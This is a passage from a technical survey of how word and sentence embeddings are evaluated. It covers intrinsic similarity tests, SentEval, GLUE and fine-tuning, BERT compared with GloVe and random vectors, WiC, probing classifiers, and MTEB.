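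To check this, Chiu and colleagues used other researchers' split of WordSim-353 into a relatedness part and a similarity part. As the window grew, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.65 on the relatedness part and from 0.75 to 0.78 on the similarity part. This is partial support at best, since their explanation suggests that the similarity score should fall. However, the similarity part is a poor test because its ratings come from the same ambiguous instructions and it leaves out pairs like coffee and cup. Hill and colleagues had found no evidence that smaller windows capture similarity better.

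Tsvetkov and colleagues compared 21 sets of vectors from several methods, including word2vec and GloVe. They also proposed a new intrinsic test, QVEC-CCA, which compares vectors with annotations by linguists. For each of 4,199 words, they calculated how often it belongs to each of 41 broad categories. "Chicken", for example, is an animal in 33% of its uses and food in 67%. The score is the highest correlation that any weighted mix of the embedding's numbers can reach with any weighted mix of the categories:

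$$\text{QVEC-CCA} = \max_{v,\,w}\ r(X^\top v,\ S^\top w)$$

*X* contains the word vectors, *S* contains the category figures, *v* and *w* are the weights, and *r* is the Pearson correlation. For the two grammatical tasks, the categories were parts of speech instead.

| Intrinsic test | Topic classification | Metaphor detection | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
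| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Similarity scores predicted results fairly well on tasks that depend on meaning, but barely predicted tagging results. With 21 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 in absolute value before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the tagging correlations, including the one for QVEC-CCA, was that large.

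Tsvetkov and colleagues call their test an effective proxy for a range of tasks, and the 0.93 for sentiment is high. But Bin Wang and colleagues tested the original QVEC, an earlier version of the measure, and judged it a poor evaluator because the linguists' categories are too crude. Another weakness is that QVEC-CCA uses only the best-matching mix, so a high score does not mean that the vectors capture most of the categories.

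### Why the studies disagree

Three of the studies tested part-of-speech tagging, which allows a direct comparison. Bin Wang and colleagues show their correlations only as a colour chart, so the last row is based on how their six main models rank in the published scores.

| Study | Models compared | WordSim-353 and tagging | SimLex-999 and tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | 9 versions of word2vec with different windows | −0.88 | 0.98 |
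| Tsvetkov and colleagues | 21 models from several methods | −0.38 | 0.20 |
| Bin Wang and colleagues | 6 different methods | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The difference between the first and last rows probably comes from what varied between the models rather than from the tagger, because Bin Wang and colleagues used the same data and network design as Chiu and colleagues. By analogy, if all pupils in a class study for ten hours a week, those who spend more of it on history have less time for maths, so good history marks go with poor maths marks. If some pupils study for two hours and others for twenty, the two marks will probably rise together.

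Chiu and colleagues' vectors are like the first class. Changing the window size trades one kind of information for another, and every score changes with it. Because the nine settings vary only the window size, they amount to little more than a single comparison. The correlation of 1.00 therefore shows that SimLex-999 and chunking both favour small windows, but not that SimLex-999 predicts how useful vectors are in general. Bin Wang and colleagues object that researchers rarely choose between vectors that differ only in window size, and suspect that the conclusion is biased.

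Their own study covers 16 models: the six methods, two sets of ready-made vectors, and a second version of all eight after the same mathematical adjustment. This is more varied, though hardly 16 independent cases. No intrinsic test had a high correlation with tagging, chunking or named entity recognition. Analogy scores were the best predictor of sentiment results, and similarity scores were better for translation. The six main models again allow some rough figures:

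| Intrinsic test | Named entities | Sentiment, network that reads in order | Sentiment, network that looks for patterns | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Analogies (3CosAdd) | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.26 | −0.09 |

Six models are too few for much confidence in any one of these numbers. WordSim-353's 0.89 for named entities, for example, did not remain strong in the full set of 16. But the better predictor of sentiment results changes with the network even though both columns use the same film reviews, so choosing the right intrinsic test required first deciding how to use the vectors.

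Large differences in intrinsic test scores could also have no practical effect. FastText, which builds a word's vector from fragments of the word, got 40.5% of the analogies right, and word2vec got 71.8%, but in named entity recognition they scored 87.10 and 87.12.

These results fit the view that intrinsic tests measure several different properties of vectors, and that some properties matter more than others for each task. They do not show that intrinsic scores are worthless. In 2020, Poliak wrote that finding intrinsic tests that predict extrinsic results was still an open problem, but noted that some newer studies had found a correlation.

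### Twenty-eight methods in January 2018

Bakarov's survey appeared three months before GLUE and describes 16 intrinsic and 12 extrinsic methods for evaluating word embeddings. It lists 14 datasets for word similarity alone, of 30 to 3,500 pairs each. Some of the rarer intrinsic methods compare vectors with eye movements during reading, with brain scans, or with how long people take to read a word after seeing a related one.

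Researchers had not agreed on which of these tests to use. According to Bakarov, engineers tended to test vectors on the tasks they cared about, while computational linguists who wanted to study meaning preferred methods from cognitive science. The linguists do not use intrinsic tests to predict usefulness, so a poor correlation with tagging is no objection for them. They still need to know whether a test measures meaning, so the problems with analogies and with WordSim-353's instructions affect them just as much.

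Bakarov argues that any comparison with data that might carry information about word meaning should count as evaluation, because nobody can define word meaning precisely enough to rule such data out. This rule makes it easy to invent new tests but gives no way to choose between them, which was the original problem.

Bakarov also concludes that extrinsic tests cannot produce an overall score for embeddings, because results on different tasks do not agree, as Schnabel and colleagues had found. Extrinsic tests are still the best choice for someone who needs vectors for one particular task. The survey's list of extrinsic tasks includes sentiment analysis, textual entailment and paraphrase detection, with MRPC and QQP as example datasets. GLUE soon included all of these and averaged the results.

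## How GLUE changed the testing of embeddings

Bakarov's survey covers 28 methods for evaluating sets of word vectors, while GLUE scores a whole system. Between these two approaches, researchers tested fixed vectors for whole sentences.

### SentEval and fixed sentence vectors

The simplest sentence vector is an average of word vectors, and a trained sentence encoder should do better. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained an encoder called InferSent on NLI pairs. They then tested whether its vectors were useful in general by using them as features in 12 tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection.

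Conneau and Kiela (2018), in *SentEval*, turned this procedure into a toolkit. Their complaint was that every research group had its own preprocessing, classifier and settings. Many of the datasets were so small that these details could change the outcome. In SentEval's classification tasks, every encoder goes through the same steps:

1. The researcher supplies a program that turns a sentence into a vector.
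2. SentEval runs it on every sentence in the dataset and never changes it.
3. SentEval trains a small classifier on the vectors. This is either logistic regression, which weights each number and adds them up, or a network with one hidden layer.
4. The classifier's accuracy on the test sentences is the score.

For NLI, the encoder encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, producing a vector *u* for the premise and a vector *v* for the hypothesis. The classifier receives both vectors, along with the absolute differences and the products of their corresponding numbers. If *u* is (2, 1) and *v* is (1, 3), the absolute differences are (1, 2) and the products are (2, 3), so the input is (2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3).

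Conneau and Kiela's own results show why the classifier has to stay the same:

| Sentence vectors | Classifier | SST-2 | TREC (question types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | Logistic regression | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| Averaged GloVe | One hidden layer | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| Averaged fastText | Logistic regression | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Averaged fastText | One hidden layer | 84.0 | 85.6 |

On SST-2, fastText leads GloVe by about two points whenever both use the same classifier. Using different classifiers can hide this difference, since GloVe with a hidden layer ties with fastText without one. Researchers can also use SentEval to compare word embeddings, as the table suggests and Conneau and Kiela mention.

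Even with the same type of classifier, the comparison may not be fair. Wieting and Kiela (2019) point out in *No Training Required* that a classifier has more parameters when the vectors are longer. InferSent's vectors have 4,096 numbers and averaged GloVe vectors have 300, so InferSent gets a more powerful classifier as well as a different encoder.

### Encoders with random weights

Wieting and Kiela asked how much of an encoder's score comes from training the encoder. They combined pretrained word vectors using networks with random parameters, and trained only SentEval's logistic regression.

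Their simplest method multiplies each word vector $e_i$ by one large random table *W*:

$$h = f_{\text{pool}}(We_1, \ldots, We_n)$$

Here *W* has 4,096 rows and 300 columns, and $f_{\text{pool}}$ combines the results for all *n* words, for example by keeping the largest value in each position. This method ignores word order. Another method, the echo state network, processes the words in order and mixes each one into a running state, also using fixed random numbers.

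They compared these methods with InferSent and with SkipThought, an older encoder that learned by predicting the sentences before and after a given one. SkipThought took about a month to train.

| Sentence vectors | SST-2 | TREC | MRPC | STS-B | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 80.0 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 70.5 | 79.9 |
| Random echo state network | 83.0 | 87.9 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 82.7 |
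| SkipThought | 82.9 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 68.9 | 82.4 |
| InferSent | 83.5 | 90.8 | 76.4 | 77.3 | 84.5 |

InferSent scores 4.7 points higher than averaged word vectors, but a random network gains 2.9 of those points without training. Wieting and Kiela found that, compared with the best random method for each task, InferSent scores 1.7 points higher on average and SkipThought 0.4 points lower. The comparison is a little unfair to SkipThought, which uses older word vectors.

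So most of the performance of these sentence vectors came from the word vectors inside them. To tell whether an encoder had learned anything about sentences, researchers had to compare it with the random version, because SentEval's scores alone did not include that baseline.

Another interpretation is that the tasks were too easy to show the benefit of a good encoder. Wang and colleagues held a similar view when they designed GLUE. They noted that many SentEval tasks are closely related to sentiment analysis, and that others, including TREC, were so close to solved that they revealed little.

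### What fine-tuning does to the comparison

Wang and colleagues objected to SentEval mainly because it did not allow attention between two sentences, which the best systems for question answering and NLI relied on. GLUE therefore dropped the requirement that a model represent each sentence as a vector.

This also opened GLUE to fine-tuning. Suppose an encoder $e$ has parameters θ and the classifier $c$ on top of it has parameters φ. For training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and an error measure *L*, the two kinds of training are:

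$$\text{Frozen: } \min_{\phi} \sum_i L\big(c_\phi(e_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \qquad \text{Fine-tuned: } \min_{\theta,\,\phi} \sum_i L\big(c_\phi(e_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Freezing leaves θ unchanged, so the score measures the vectors the model started with. Fine-tuning changes θ and φ together, so a model that starts with poor vectors could still score well if it learns quickly from the labels.

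Torregrossa, Allesiardo and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on training and evaluation of word embeddings*, ran into this problem with static embeddings. They noticed that the gaps between different sets of vectors shrank when they let training adjust the vectors. The survey's main comparison therefore keeps the static vectors fixed, but it fine-tunes BERT:

| Embeddings | Named entities (F1) | Sentiment, five classes (F1) | News topics (F1) |
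|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 82.0 | 34.6 | 90.8 |
| word2vec | 85.8 | 41.5 | 91.9 |
| fastText | 86.6 | 39.1 | 91.7 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 47.1 | 93.7 |

Torregrossa and colleagues attribute BERT's lead to its use of context. Context probably accounts for much of it, but BERT is also the only model here whose parameters could adapt to the task, and we can't tell from the table how much each advantage contributed.

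GLUE does not require fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested GenSen, InferSent and other encoders by training only a classifier on top, much as SentEval does. Researchers can therefore still use the GLUE datasets to evaluate a set of vectors in isolation, but a leaderboard score does not show whether they did so.

### BERT against GloVe and random vectors

Arora, May and colleagues (2020) ran that kind of experiment in *Contextual Embeddings*. They froze word vectors from three sources (the smaller BERT, GloVe and a random number generator) and trained a network on top of each. On the GLUE tasks, the network was of the same general type as in GLUE's launch systems. The table gives each task's main metric.

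| Task | BERT, frozen | GloVe | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 61.0 | 58.5 | 59.2 |
| MRPC | 84.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| QQP | 86.5 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| QNLI | 84.6 | 75.1 | 68.8 |
| MNLI | 78.8 | 66.8 | 61.7 |
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| STS-B | 85.6 | 65.8 | 56.5 |
| CoLA | 51.7 | 11.6 | 17.1 |
| Average | 78.0 | 64.2 | 61.5 |

The random vectors do surprisingly well, even though they contain no information about meaning. Each word has the same vector every time it occurs, so the network can learn from the labels that a particular vector tends to appear in positive reviews. GloVe adds the information that "thrilling" and "gripping" are similar, which helps most when the training data contains only one of them.

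BERT leads GloVe by 13.8 points on average, and CoLA alone accounts for more than a third of that gap. Arora and colleagues write that simpler vectors often come within 5 to 10 points of BERT. This holds for GloVe on four of the eight GLUE tasks and on all seven other tasks they tried, six of which are short classification tasks such as sentiment or question type. Their claim therefore fits easy tasks better than it fits GLUE.

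GloVe and random vectors improved quickly as Arora and colleagues added training examples, which usually narrowed the gap with BERT. But on MNLI, BERT trained on a sixteenth of the data (about 24,500 pairs) still beat GloVe trained on all of it. On CoLA, BERT needed only a 256th of the data, or about 33 sentences, to do so.

Arora and colleagues add that at a large technology company, GloVe and random vectors matched BERT on tasks with far more data. They offer this only as an anecdote, because the data is private.

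They also looked at which sentences benefit from context. On GLUE's diagnostic set, BERT's contextual vectors did much better than GloVe and random vectors only on predicate-argument structure, where the correlation was 0.33 for BERT and 0.20 for each of the others. The three were about level on lexical semantics, logic and knowledge.

For name recognition and sentiment, Arora and colleagues divided the test examples in half by three properties and compared BERT's lead in each half:

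- Complexity, such as a name that runs over several words.
- Ambiguity, such as "Washington", which can be a person, a place or an organisation.
- Words that are rare or absent in the training data.

BERT's lead over random vectors was larger in the harder half in 19 of 21 comparisons. Its lead over GloVe was also larger in the harder half in 11 of 14 comparisons for complexity and ambiguity. Unseen words made little difference to its lead over GloVe, presumably because GloVe had already learned vectors for them from its own training text.

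On MNLI, replacing GloVe with frozen BERT vectors raises accuracy from 66.8% to 78.8%, and the smaller BERT reaches about 84% with fine-tuning. Better vectors therefore seem to account for about twelve points of the improvement and fine-tuning for about five. This split is only approximate because the systems differ in other ways, such as the extra network on top of the frozen version.

### GLUE in surveys of word embeddings

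Surveys of word embeddings contain less evidence than one might expect that GLUE became the standard test.

*A survey of word embeddings based on deep learning* (Wang, Zhou and Jiang, 2019) focuses on models and their remaining problems. A reader's outline of it on the Chinese website CSDN has headings for classic models, unseen words, context and languages other than English, but none for evaluation.

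*From static to dynamic word representations* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) covers evaluation. Its reference list includes WordSim-353, Schnabel and colleagues' study, Bakarov's survey, SNLI, MNLI, SQuAD and BERT, but not the GLUE paper, even though two GLUE tasks come from MNLI and SQuAD.

In their survey, Torregrossa and colleagues correctly note that people use GLUE widely, but they also write that it "was proposed to evaluate word embedding models". Wang and colleagues did not present it that way, and GLUE accepts systems that use no vectors at all. The remark shows that by 2021 some embedding researchers had come to see GLUE as a test of their own subject.

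But GLUE takes up only one paragraph of the survey, while similarity, analogies and categorisation (sorting word vectors into groups such as animals and tools) each get a subsection. For the extrinsic tests in their own comparison, Torregrossa and colleagues chose recognising names, classifying sentiment and classifying news by topic. The sentiment data comes from the same film reviews as SST-2, but has five classes instead of two.

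They also describe measures that need neither human ratings nor a task. One is the effective rank of a table of word vectors, which estimates how many independent directions the vectors really use:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The numbers $s_i$, called singular values, measure how far the vectors spread out along each direction. Two directions with equal spread give an effective rank of 2. If the values are 9 and 1, the effective rank is 1.4, because the vectors lie almost on a line. Effective rank is quick to calculate, but random vectors would score very well, so a high value alone does not show that the vectors are good.

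Later work kept the old framework too. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Existing Word Embedding Approaches* (2023) still divides tests into intrinsic and extrinsic. It describes extrinsic tests as slow and expensive but much more informative, which is close to what researchers wrote in 2016.

### How much of the change GLUE caused

ELMo, GLUE and BERT all appeared in 2018, so some of the changes credited to GLUE might have happened anyway because of the new models.

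The order of events suggests that GLUE did not play a large role in the move away from similarity and analogy tests. Peters and colleagues published ELMo two months before GLUE. They tested it on six tasks, including question answering, NLI and named entity recognition, and reported no word similarity or analogy scores. Conneau and Kiela's paper, which also came out before GLUE, cites the studies by Chiu, Faruqui and their colleagues as evidence that embedding evaluation had problems.

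Contextual embeddings would also have displaced the older tests for a technical reason. A similarity test needs one vector for "cup" and one for "mug", but BERT has a different vector for "cup" in every sentence. Torregrossa and colleagues also write that intrinsic tests suit static embeddings and do not deal with contextual ones. A researcher could average a word's vectors over many sentences, but that discards the context that BERT adds.

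Static embeddings provide a rough control group. Researchers working on them had equal access to GLUE, and averaged GloVe vectors were one of its launch baselines. If GLUE itself had been the main cause of the change in testing, tests of static embeddings should have changed too. Torregrossa and colleagues' survey suggests that they mostly didn't, and Carlson and colleagues' 2025 tests of their new GloVe vectors hadn't changed either. This evidence is consistent but covers only a handful of cases.

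Researchers who needed to compare sentence embeddings are a second group that kept using tests of the vectors themselves. *DefSent* (2021), which trains sentence vectors on dictionary definitions, still uses SentEval with logistic regression, three years after GLUE. *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (2022) applies the same approach to Spanish and gives the original reason that simple, predefined classifiers keep the modelling from shifting to the classifier.

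GLUE probably changed how researchers compared the new pretrained models. Without it, BERT's developers might have used ELMo's six tasks or chosen their own. GLUE gave everyone the same nine tasks, with hidden test answers and one overall score, and the BERT, MT-DNN and RoBERTa papers all reported results on it. GLUE made fine-tuned models easy to rank just as fine-tuning started to work. The success of fine-tuning, rather than GLUE itself, made fixed vectors seem less important.

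### The same word in two sentences

Torregrossa and colleagues conclude that researchers can assess contextual embeddings only through extrinsic tasks. They overlook a test that was designed to assess such embeddings and was already part of SuperGLUE.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, give a system two sentences containing the same noun or verb and ask whether it has the same meaning in both. *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) quotes this pair:

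- Stream of consciousness
- Two streams of development run through American history

The official answer is that "stream" has different meanings in the two sentences. A static embedding has the same vector for "stream" in both, so that vector cannot help distinguish the meanings. Half the answers are "same" and half are "different", so a system that relied on the vector alone would score 50%.

The dataset was built mostly automatically. The sentences are usage examples from WordNet (a large database of English word senses), VerbNet and Wiktionary, and each label depends on whether those resources list the two uses under the same sense. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs of very close senses and used no word in more than three examples.

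WiC can test vectors directly. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) does this without any training on WiC. It builds a vector for every dictionary sense, finds the sense nearest to the word's contextual vector in each sentence, and answers "same" if the two senses match. The paper uses this method rather than a trained classifier because the result reveals more about what the model's vectors already contain. In SuperGLUE, by contrast, teams fine-tune the whole model on WiC's training set, so the score has the same ambiguity as other GLUE-style scores.

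In 2023 the leading SuperGLUE systems were still behind people on WiC, although people scored only 80.0%. That low score may be due not only to difficulty but also to ambiguous pairs. In the "stream" pair, for example, both uses are figurative and describe something that flows continuously, so a sensible person could call them the same.

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *WiC is Not WSD*. In their example, "club" refers once to a social or sports club and once to a decision-making body. Annotators treated both uses as one meaning, an organised group, while a language model classified them as two. WiC does not specify how fine the distinctions should be, so the model has to infer how finely the annotators drew them.

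Zhou and colleagues gave six open language models two sets of WiC-style questions. The coarse set covers 20 words with clearly separate senses. The fine set has 1,185 new pairs from WordNet, written because models may have seen the original WiC in training. Half of the runs included a list of the word's possible senses. The table shows the six models' average accuracy.

| Questions | Explanation before the answer | Without the list of senses | With the list |
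|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | No | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Coarse | Yes | 78.5 | 84.9 |
| Fine | No | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Fine | Yes | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The list raised the average by four to six points in every setting, but it did not help every model. The smallest Mistral model fell from 73.0% to 61.5% on the coarse questions when it had to explain its answer, perhaps because it could not handle the longer prompt. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 96.1% on the same questions with both the list and an explanation.

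The improvement fits the idea that models lacked the annotators' standard, but it is not conclusive because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a list of definitions also gives the model the word's possible meanings. Two other results support their interpretation. Asking models for an explanation helped on the coarse questions but slightly hurt on the fine ones, where a model searching for differences will always find some. Reviewers also traced many of the errors to doubtful labels or to disagreement about where one sense ends and the next begins.

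The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures don't show what current systems can do. The problem with the labels will affect newer models too, since a model that understands both uses of "club" perfectly can still be marked wrong.

### Probing classifiers

Another way to examine vectors is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to extract one piece of information from them. If a probe can predict from a sentence vector whether the main verb is in the past tense, the vector must contain information about tense.

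Probes bring back SentEval's method of a frozen encoder with a small classifier on top, but they ask about grammar or word content instead of useful tasks. SentEval includes ten of them, and Wieting and Kiela used them on their random encoders. Here are four:

| Sentence vectors | Which of 1,000 words is present | Verb tense | Neighbouring words swapped | Clauses swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 87.5 | 83.7 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
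| Random echo state network | 92.4 | 86.6 | 62.9 | 60.3 |
| InferSent | 93.5 | 86.8 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| SkipThought | 79.9 | 90.2 | 69.4 | 68.9 |

InferSent's 86.8% accuracy on tense is weak evidence that it learned about tense, because a random network gets 86.6%. Even averaging word vectors gets 83.7%, since a single word like "walked" can show the tense. On swapped neighbours, where guessing gives 50%, the random network does better than InferSent. SkipThought does best on both kinds of swap, which suggests that it does poorly on SentEval's ordinary tasks partly because scores on those tasks depend little on word order.

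Another objection is that the probe may learn the task by itself, since it trains on thousands of labelled examples. Even if the vectors only identify the words, a powerful enough probe can memorise that "lake" is a noun and "walked" a verb, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the encoder had organised words by grammar.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "lake" might always count as type 17, and trained the same probe to predict the random labels. No encoder could have learned these in pretraining, so any success on them is the probe's own work. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

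$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

Suppose a simple probe and a larger one both score 97% on parts of speech, but on random labels the simple probe scores 71% and the larger one 92%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 26 and 5 points. The larger probe's 97% is much weaker evidence about the vectors, because that probe could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising words.

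Low selectivity means that this probe cannot show that the model holds the information, though the information may still be there. Even a probe with high selectivity can detect information that the model never uses. Ravishankar and colleagues had a different kind of good control for their word-order probe, a model with no information about word positions.

### MTEB and new static embeddings

Fixed vectors have since become important again for practical reasons. A search engine can calculate a vector for each of a million documents once, store the vectors, and compare each new query's vector with them by cosine similarity. A fine-tuned BERT that reads the query and a document together would have to run a million times for every query.

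The usual benchmark for such vectors is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues released in 2022. It began with 58 datasets and eight kinds of task, including search, clustering, classification and sentence similarity. Like SentEval, it leaves the embedding model unchanged. For classification it trains a logistic regression on the vectors, and for search and similarity it compares the vectors directly.

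MTEB's results can be very different from GLUE's. The table shows scores from the original MTEB paper for averaged GloVe vectors and for the smaller BERT, whose word vectors Muennighoff and colleagues averaged without fine-tuning.

| MTEB tasks, English | Averaged GloVe | Averaged BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 61.9 | 54.4 |
| Search | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Average of all 56 English datasets | 42.0 | 38.3 |

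On MNLI, fine-tuned BERT beats averaged GloVe by about 28 points. On MTEB, BERT without fine-tuning scores lower than GloVe overall and about half as high in search. It still leads in classification, where a classifier can learn which numbers in the vectors matter. Neither BERT's pretraining nor fine-tuning on GLUE requires the cosine between two averaged vectors to reflect how similar the texts are. A high GLUE score is therefore poor evidence that a model's unadjusted vectors will be good for search. Developers now train embedding models specifically to put matching texts close together, often starting from BERT or a similar model.

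This is one pair of models, chosen because the contrast is clear. GLUE and MTEB scores might agree more closely among models that have all had such training.

The multilingual extension, MMTEB, followed in 2025 with more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. It ranks models by Borda count instead of average score.

Researchers test new static embeddings in one of two ways, depending on what the embeddings are for. Carlson and colleagues tested their 2025 GloVe vectors much as researchers did before GLUE, with analogies, word similarity and name recognition, and also checked which new words the vocabulary covered. The new vectors did about as well as the old ones on analogies and similarity, and better on name recognition in recent news. The analogy and similarity tests evidently could not detect this improvement because most of their words meant the same in 2014 as in 2024.

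Model2Vec compresses a sentence-embedding model into a table with one fixed vector per word or word fragment. Its vectors are as static as word2vec's, but it belongs with the search models, and its developers report MTEB scores. It is meant to represent whole texts quickly on a cheap computer, so a benchmark of text vectors is the natural test. The benchmark also lets its developers compare the small table directly with the large model it came from.
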